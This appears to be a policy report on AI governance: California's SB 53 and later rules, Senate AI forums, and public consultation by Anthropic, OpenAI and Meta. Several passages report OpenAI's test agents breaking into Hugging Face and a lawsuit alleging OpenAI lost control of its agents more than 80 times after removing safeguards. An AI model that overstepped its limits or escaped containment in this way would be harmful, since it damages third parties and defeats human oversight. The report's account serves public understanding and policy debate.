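The law took effect on 1 January 2026. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, became the first major company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

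This document was new and separate from the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company has good reason to limit the legal document to what it is sure it will do and keep its more ambitious promises elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is also legally unclear.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* sets out the requirement. The regular risk reports that Anthropic promised in February 2026 could be a response to this duty as well as to the European code.

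The law's first big test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the reporting rules cover a limited set of incidents outside an evaluation, such as death, injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. OpenAI's agents had started inside an evaluation. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the break-in was reportable under California's law or similar laws in New York and Illinois.

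The state learned of the incident because OpenAI chose to announce it. SB 53 is supposed to give the government evidence about AI risks. Seven months after it took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, the Assembly committee on privacy, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Both may be right, but an auditor hired under SB 1047 would have had only a few months to find the weakness before the agents did.

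OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It also paused some internal work on its model Astra after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). The pause is a change in practice, and SB 53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to follow its own framework. But OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, which is a more obvious reason for caution.

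### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice (2026). He sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from experimental models and then failing to contain or monitor them properly. It also says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

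A court has yet to judge these allegations. If the figure is right, an investigation found dozens of incidents of the kind that a reporting law might be expected to reveal. Bonta sued under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under SB 53, so the working group's report will deserve little of the credit if the suit forces OpenAI to change how it tests models.

### The Senate's nine forums

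The Senate's process began with a broader aim, as Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wanted in 2023 to lay the foundation for AI policy in general. He worked with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held three briefings for senators that summer and then nine AI Insight Forums between September and December.

Schumer wanted the forums to replace ordinary hearings, in which senators ask the questions. Experts would talk to one another, "trying to come to some consensus", while senators and their staff listened, according to VentureBeat. The forums took place in private, which drew criticism. Guests expected at the first included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, along with union and civil rights leaders, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023). Another expected guest was Deborah Raji, a Berkeley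 researcher who later helped write the California report.

One of the last two forums was on "Risk, Alignment & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Axios (2023) lists among its participants Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The nine forums had 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023). By December, Schumer was calling comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious".

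The four senators published a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. They supported spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, but mostly left Senate committees to consider what rules to write. IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap. Most other reactions ranged from disappointment to condemnation, as the title of Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024) suggests.

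Congress has acted on at least one subject in the roadmap. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act does not affect how developers test frontier models or decide whether to release them. No developer appears to have said that the forums changed its safety practices.

### Why only California passed a law

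The working group's advice could become law through Wiener's bill, which three advocacy groups were already sponsoring when the report came out. The Senate roadmap had no such bill. But having a bill and sponsors has not been enough in Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill on catastrophic risks, and Senate negotiators were working on another by September, but Congress has passed neither.

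California's working group also had a narrower task: it had to advise on frontier models, whereas the Senate's forums ranged from national security to catastrophic risk. A recommendation that developers report incidents is much easier to turn into a clause of a bill than a list of subjects for several committees to consider. Again, though, the House draft of 2026 was about as specific as SB 53.

Industry support seems to have mattered less in getting SB 53 signed into law than removing the parts that companies disliked most. Anthropic backed the bill and OpenAI fought it, but Newsom signed it. Developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them to publish one burdened them far less than compulsory audits would have.

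The best explanation is that supporters of a law in California had to persuade only one more person, Governor Newsom. The legislature had already passed a stronger bill in 2024, which he vetoed. He had asked for evidence, chosen the people who would supply it and released their report himself, so vetoing a milder bill based on their advice would have been awkward. A federal law needs the support of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president. The four senators who ran the forums could not secure any of this support, and Schumer's party lost control of the Senate in the 2024 election.

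The working group therefore had a real but modest influence. The Governor of California (2026) credits its report with helping to bring about SB 53, an account that also puts Newsom's veto of the bill's predecessor, SB 1047, in a good light. The panel may have given him a respectable way to delay a law he did not want, but if he would have vetoed SB 1047 anyway, it probably helped California get a law sooner.

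New York is a rough comparison. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill by Assemblyman Alex Bores, in June 2025 without a similar panel, so a state can agree on such a law without one. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only in December, in a version reworked to resemble SB 53. New York still gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California.

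Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds the yearly outside audits that California had dropped. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in both states. Singer helped lead the writing of the California report, so he is not neutral, but the similarities between the laws support the claim. The working group may have influenced the content of these laws more than whether states passed them.

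### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could still undo much of this. When Newsom released the working group's report in June 2025, Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, and his office titled its announcement *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). Two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

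The two congressional drafts of 2026 offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's House draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

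The House draft would probably keep developers under a duty much like SB 53's but prevent California from adding to it. The Senate draft could go further than any state has, because no state can yet block a frontier model before release. SB 53 itself accommodates some federal rules by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least as strict as California's, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

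### A second panel in California

After the incidents of 2026, Newsom turned to experts again. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, and on 23 September he named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. The state published its recommendations on 18 November, eight weeks after he appointed the advisers, while the first working group had taken most of a year.

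The new proposals are much tougher than SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. They could also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

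The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 required outside checks and a means of shutting models down. Both ideas returned with his support after the break-ins. The new panel may have worked out how to apply them, but the break-ins probably did more than either panel to change his mind.

Newsom has signed two related laws this year. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. In early December he was also planning an order to let agencies prepare for new safety laws before the legislature passes them, as Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*. He leaves office in January, so the next governor will decide whether to sign those new laws.

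## Public input into the rules for Claude and ChatGPT

California and the Senate mostly consulted experts, executives and campaigners, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked members of the public how their chatbots should behave. Both companies publish descriptions of the behaviour they want from their models, Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for an experimental version of Claude. In 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers for OpenAI. Company staff decided how to use the results both times, and outsiders can trace only small changes to the public's input.

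### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly through *Constitutional AI*. The model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and compares pairs of answers to judge which one fits a principle better. Training then makes it more likely to give answers like the ones it preferred. In 2023 these principles were short instructions, such as to choose the least insulting or hateful response. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate a list like this much more easily than the thousands of separate judgements by paid raters that companies also use in training.

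Anthropic's staff had compiled the original list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To find out what the public would write instead, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco. For the study, published as *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot with such people had produced poor data.

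The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to cast at least 30 votes before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
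3. They chose the statements that had the most support across different groups of voters.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

For the third step, software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. It estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, then multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If only half of the second group agreed, the score fell to 0.45, even if the first group was much larger and most participants agreed with the statement.

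The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement with 90% and 80% support would have just missed it. They matched the number because they thought this made the training more likely to work, and they acknowledge that they could have drawn the line elsewhere.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority that forms one of the two groups, but it protects a minority scattered across both much less. If 14% of each group opposed a rule and everyone else supported it, the rule would score 0.74 and enter the constitution.

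### How the public's rules changed the model

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on avoiding bad behaviour.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers used in training. Both models were the same size as Claude Instant 1.2, which was smaller and cheaper than Anthropic's main model. Their scores were almost identical on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

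The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested the models with questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, to see whether they would fall back on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's rules was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public's rules specifically mentioned. This is reasonable evidence that a rule written by members of the public can change how a model behaves.

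Neither model leaned further left or right than the other, but the public's model matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the participants, a representative sample of Americans, had asked for an impartial chatbot and may not have wanted one that shared their views.

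The public's model was more likely to answer controversial questions that had a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are confident that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful. The models' harm ratings differed by 22 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, which means that people would prefer one model in about 53 of every 100 comparisons. It is not certain which model did better, because the difference was only just statistically significant and the paper calls the rating "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

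Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, and they gave the models no guidance on what to do when two rules conflicted. Participants could vote for a chatbot that is as helpful as possible and for one that avoids harm, but nobody asked them what the chatbot should do when being helpful would cause harm.

### What reached Claude

Anthropic trained these two models for research, but one idea from the experiment seems to have reached its product. In 2024, Anthropic apparently added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the experiment for it. If so, public input probably did cause the change. Anthropic's earlier constitution discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility, which the participants had asked for. Still, this was one addition to a list of dozens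 of principles.

Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a much longer document that explains both what the company wants from Claude and why. According to Fortune, Anthropic thinks models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations. A one-line rule backed by a public vote has no obvious place in such a document, and even if the idea behind the rule survived, outsiders would struggle to trace it to the vote.

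The title page of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists as authors five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. It thanks Anthropic's staff and external reviewers but does not mention the public. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements at the end, including two Catholic clergy.

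A reviewer such as a bishop trained in moral theology can read the whole document and point out where two of its values conflict, which Polis voters couldn't do. But fifteen invited reviewers can't establish what the public wants, and Anthropic was free to ignore them too. After the document came out, Lawfare wrote that its importance would depend partly on which outsiders may help shape it.

### OpenAI's grants and first pilots

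OpenAI began by funding outside teams to work out how to consult the public. Its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, announced in May 2023, gave $100,000 each to ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams built and tested tools such as video discussions, voting systems and public audits of AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what they learned.

Some of the findings cast doubt on relying on a single survey. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI than others. A team in the Philippines struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition worked badly in local languages, so better recruitment alone would not have properly included those speakers.

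One team, Collective Dialogues, had more encouraging results. It combined group discussion with AI tools and expert editing to write policies for AI assistants. Every guideline it produced with American participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccines. However, each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and they strongly disliked the results of a majority vote.

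In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public views and feeding them into its models. It also planned to test the grant teams' prototypes. It published the first Model Spec that May and a major revision in February 2025, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). By then about 1,000 people had reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behaviour in its pilot studies. OpenAI said early insights from these pilots had "directly informed some modifications", but this claim is too general for outsiders to check.

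### Ranking answers in 19 countries

The study that followed is much better documented. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw five to twenty prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and its model GPT-4o produced the fourth.

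OpenAI then gave another model, GPT-5 Thinking, the Model Spec and asked it to rank the same answers by how well they followed it. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of answers, a participant who ranked four answers A, B, C, D and a model that ranked them A, C, B, D would disagree only about B and C, and so agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. A model that ranked answers at random would agree on about half the pairs.

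The 80% does not mean that the public approved 80% of the Model Spec, because participants never saw the rules. Another model might also have interpreted the rules differently. GPT-5 Thinking had learned from data about human preferences before the study, so some of the agreement could have come from that training rather than from the Spec. However, OpenAI deliberately chose contentious subjects, so agreement might well have been higher on ordinary requests.

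People agreed most with the Spec's principles on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways to turn these disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model searched for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model then judged whether participants' comments supported them. The researcher noticed, but the automated method missed, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, no researcher could read every response if OpenAI consulted far more people.

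Nobody showed the finished proposals to the participants. OpenAI acknowledged that it might have misinterpreted what the participants meant, and that people might not accept a largely automated process as legitimate.

### Which proposals OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered the proposals alongside the company's safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the participants had not seen. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same decisions.

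| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | The old wording was open to interpretation |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | OpenAI already favoured this, but wanted more work on safeguards |

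The adopted change clarified the old text, which allowed "general persuasive political content". A cautious model might have interpreted that as excluding a speech supporting a named candidate. The new text explicitly allowed such a speech if it was for a broad audience. Both versions prohibited exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

OpenAI credited the public with this change to its written policy. But it classed a change as a clarification only when it already agreed with what participants wanted, so the study seems to have helped OpenAI find unclear wording without changing its position. A large share of participants supported erotica that OpenAI already intended to allow, but they still had to wait for it.

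Both proposals that OpenAI held back would have loosened its restrictions, so giving the public more power would not always have made ChatGPT more cautious. OpenAI also had a good objection to tailored political content. Someone who ranks one persuasive letter can easily judge whether it is well written and fair, but not what would happen if a campaign sent a different letter to each of ten million voters.

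### The Model Spec after the study

OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec. It has updated the document at least four times since the study, in October and December 2025 and in August and October 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the ways the public can give feedback.

The reason for rejecting tailored political content remains in OpenAI's rules. The 27 October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for eroding participation in civic life. This is one of OpenAI's *red lines*, the limits that no user or developer can change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

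The August 2026 update covered topics such as how ChatGPT should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The October update was much larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI also removed most of the guidance on style. Mowshowitz found many passages moved or reworded but thought the new Spec was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He regretted the loss of sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, which he considered more than matters of style.

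The sentence on political content may be somewhere in the reorganised text, but the 2025 study seems to have had little influence on the reorganisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the changes in detail and attributes none of them to public input. OpenAI said it adopted the new structure because more capable models need to understand people's values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

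OpenAI did ask the public where they disagree with the new balance, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). But it asked after publishing the document, and an open invitation mostly attracts people who already follow OpenAI closely. The 2025 study at least recruited people from a range of backgrounds.

The company also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A member of the public who gets a rule in the Spec changed may therefore have to wait to see any effect on ChatGPT.

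### Why discussion would tell the companies more

Huang and colleagues distinguish two schools of thought about consulting the public. *Social choice* theory concerns how to combine people's preferences fairly, as in an election. In *deliberative* theory, people should first discuss the arguments, because doing so may change their preferences. Polis falls between the two, since participants vote on one another's ideas but can't reply to them. OpenAI's participants did not see what the others thought.

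For example, OpenAI acknowledged that people had judged erotica in isolation, without weighing children's safety or the risk that adults would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In a discussion, a participant who wanted fewer restrictions might hear from someone who had seen teenagers get past an age check. She might then change her mind, or still favour allowing erotica but only with stronger age checks. The second answer would be more useful to OpenAI than her ranking of four responses, because it would give the company a condition it could act on.

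Discussion would also help with conflicts between rules. Most people will vote for both honesty and kindness. If a group has to agree on what Claude should tell a grieving man who asks whether he could have saved his wife, it will find out which of the two it puts first and why.

Group discussion has drawbacks too. It costs more per person, confident speakers can dominate it, and the organisers influence the outcome by choosing the briefing material. Polis gave each of its 1,002 participants an equal vote, and none of them had to speak in public. But OpenAI had paid for several experiments with group discussion in 2023, and Meta has used discussion in its own public consultations, so OpenAI knew of practical alternatives when it asked people to work alone in 2025.

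Better discussion would not have given the participants more power. Anthropic's researchers decided which statements were relevant and how many to include, and its staff later wrote the constitution that Claude now uses. OpenAI chose the prompts, the answers and the final changes. It also said that the higher a rule was in its hierarchy, the less likely it was to change. The top rules bind everybody and the lower ones are defaults, so the public had the best chance of changing rules that users could already override.

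OpenAI's final say is easier to defend for some rules than for others. If most people in a survey wanted ChatGPT to help with making weapons, OpenAI would be right to refuse. It is less clear why the company needed the final say on how readily ChatGPT should criticise a conspiracy theory, for example. OpenAI could have promised in advance to adopt whatever a representative group decided on a few such questions, or to publish its reason each time it refused, as it did for tailored political content and erotica.

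### Dangerous capabilities, security and release

Neither company asked the public about the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk. A constitution or Model Spec can require a model to refuse when someone asks how to make a pathogen, but it can't prevent theft of the model's weights or settle whether the company should release a model whose refusals are easy to get around. The companies' safety frameworks cover those decisions. Larch, the invented developer, could adopt every rule its users voted for and still give the biologists only five days to test its model.

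The experiments' design excluded such questions. Anthropic's researchers asked for rules about how a chatbot should behave. They removed a suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. They would presumably also have removed a proposal that an independent laboratory should test every new model before release. This was sensible in an experiment on training, but the results therefore don't show what the participants thought of Anthropic's testing or security.

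Some rules for behaviour do bear on serious risks. The Model Spec of October 2026 has a new section requiring the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI also changed the rule on controlling side effects, such as damage to files or systems outside the task, so that users can now override it, which nobody could before. Mowshowitz was pleased by the first change and sorry about the second, although the second may make little practical difference. After the break-in at Hugging Face, both changes concern the public far more than ChatGPT's style does, but people ranking answers to contentious questions were unlikely to provide guidance on either.

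Deciding how much danger is acceptable in return for a model's benefits is partly a question of values, and the companies' own safety frameworks leave it largely unanswered. Judging whether a model is dangerous is more technical, and a company could reasonably say that most people can't do it. Working out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, for example, takes biologists and a laboratory.

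Larch could put that question to a representative group. Suppose its new model would speed up the search for antibiotics, but its biologists think there is a small chance it would also help someone start an epidemic. The biologists would estimate that chance and explain how unsure they were. The group would then discuss how low the chance had to be before Larch could release the model, and how long patients should wait while Larch improved its safeguards.

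## Deliberative polls at Meta and citizens' panels outside the companies

Meta, which makes the Llama models and the Meta AI chatbot, has gone further than Anthropic or OpenAI in letting members of the public discuss questions about AI before answering them. Since 2022 it has held a series of Community Forums, nearly all with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Governments and nonprofits have also run AI panels with no developer in charge. It is hard to find a case where either kind of discussion stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do.

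### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, developed the *deliberative poll* in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a representative sample of the public, give people information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how this worked in October 2023, when Meta asked what principles should guide chatbots:

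1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A third of them were interested in taking part.
2. The researchers invited about 4,000 of these people. They assigned another 1,500 to a control group, whose members would answer both surveys without discussing anything.
3. The 1,545 people who took part received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against.
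4. They spent a weekend in small video discussions. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had not spoken.
5. Experts answered questions that the groups had agreed on, and then everyone took the survey again.

If opinions change among the people who talked but not in the control group, the discussion probably caused the change.

The researchers describe the participants as highly representative, but fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first surveyed took part. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't fully correct for any special interest participants had in chatbots.

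Some opinions changed a good deal. Support for making chatbots human-like rose from 38% to 54% in Spain, while opposition rose from 37% to 45% in Germany. Among Americans, opposition to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them rose from 36% to 52%. But discussion also led some Americans to favor a weaker safeguard. The share who wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a bot in every reply fell from 34% to 19%, as more came to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice at registration.

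Meta slightly exaggerated how much participants' views changed. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, its governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer, wrote that participants' perspectives had shifted by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That figure matches the largest gain in Stanford's test of factual knowledge, which was on a question about what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". The largest change on any proposal was about 16 percentage points. Broxmeyer also wrote that discussion had increased support for chatbots using past conversations if people know about it. Support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany.

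### The later forums

In October 2024, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. They supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users have some control, and preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

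The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an industry-wide forum that Meta then held with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in November 2025. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They became more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action.

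This last condition matters for safety because an agent that has to ask first can do less damage. But it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were in internal tests rather than working for a customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six companies, and the forum's main findings did not cover testing before release or the security of model weights.

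### What Meta says it did with the results

Before the 2023 forum, Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) said only that the resulting principles "could then help inform our systems". In April 2025 the Stanford lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it was acting on the results. Meta now promises to update the public periodically on how each forum is affecting its decisions. The table shows what Meta had reported by June 2026.

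| Forum | Participants | Effect reported by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying in the metaverse, 2022 | 6,488 in 32 countries | A "mute assist" tool for virtual worlds |
| Chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | User notifications, an approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default for AI agents |
| AI agents, 2024 | 887 in five countries | None named |
| AI agents, industry-wide, 2025 | 503 in two countries | None named |
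| Wearable devices, 2025 | 550 in two countries | Briefings for product teams |

The clearest example is mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public areas of Meta's virtual worlds. Meta says the 2022 forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer the tool to the people who build those worlds. On its page about the forum, Meta describes it as a pilot to establish proof of concept and, oddly, does not mention mute assist.

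The nearest equivalents for AI come from the 2023 forum. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the results guided features such as notifications and helped a team choose a more neutral experience as the starting point for AI agents. Meta does not say which products these decisions affected, when it made them or what it had planned before. The company also had good commercial reasons, independent of the forum, to give its chatbots a memory.

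Meta reports what participants in its 2024 and 2025 forums on agents wanted, but does not report any decision that followed. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says product teams receive briefings on the results, which is only the first step towards using them.

### Advertising and romantic chatbots

Some of Meta's later decisions fit poorly with what participants wanted. In October 2025 the company announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and recommendations they see. It promised to notify users, but the only way to opt out was to stop using Meta AI (Fortune, 2025).

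The 2023 forum had not considered this exact policy, which uses people's conversations with chatbots to personalise advertising. Its closest question was whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise conversations. In the United States, 43% were in favour when the proposal did not mention permission, and 71% when it required the user's permission. In Germany, the figures were 32% and 58%. Meta's advertising policy notifies people but gives them little choice.

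Users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea are exempt from the policy, according to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*. The exemption covers the two European countries that took part in the forum but not Brazil or the United States. Participants in all four countries preferred to be asked for permission, so the exemption probably has more to do with European law than with the forum.

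The difference is starker on romance. After the discussions, between 73% and 78% of participants in each country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. Sixteen months after Stanford published those results, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*.

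The forum's proposals on romance did not single out children, and a company could reasonably give adults more freedom than the majority wanted. But Meta says participants stressed the needs of vulnerable users and that this informed its product strategy. If it did, the participants' input still did not stop the company from adopting or keeping those rules. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Meta revised them only after Reuters made them public.

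### The Oversight Board

Meta responds much more formally to its Oversight Board, founded in 2020. The board's members, who have included human rights lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister, review disputed decisions about posts and accounts. Meta has pledged to follow the board's rulings on individual cases unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's wider policy recommendations, but it replies publicly to each one.

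By the autumn of 2022, Meta had committed to carrying out 75% of the recommendations or exploring whether it could, according to its *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022). A year later the figure was 77%. These figures overstate what Meta agreed to do, because exploring a recommendation can end in a refusal. In the third quarter of 2023, Meta said it had completed work on 16 recommendations but had implemented only seven of them in full. One of its changes that quarter clarified the rules on veiled threats.

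Meta's Oversight Board can't force the company to accept a recommendation. In 2023 it recommended suspending the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had threatened his opponents with violence in a video. Meta did not suspend the account, but critics could see that it had not followed the board's recommendation.

The 2023 forum had no such procedure. The publication Democracy Technologies observed the discussions and found that some participants were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen to the results. Meta had not agreed in advance how it would respond. Kris Rose, its head of governance insights, accepted that it was fair to ask whether a company was truly committed to using the results.

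It is harder for a company to respond to a poll than to a board's recommendation, because a poll produces percentages that vary by country. However, Meta knew the 38 proposals in advance and could have published a response to each. That would have required it to say in 2024 whether it agreed that chatbots should stick to friendly companionship. The people who wrote or reviewed the chatbot rules could then have checked them against an official position, and outsiders could have seen that something had gone wrong without a leaked document.

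### Panels without a developer

A panel run by a government or nonprofit can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, but the company has even less reason to listen to it.

During the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, the British nonprofit Connected by Data brought together members of the public from across England for the People's Panel on AI. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* lists the Mozilla Foundation among its supporters. The panel questioned experts, attended the summit's fringe events and followed news from the summit. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI.

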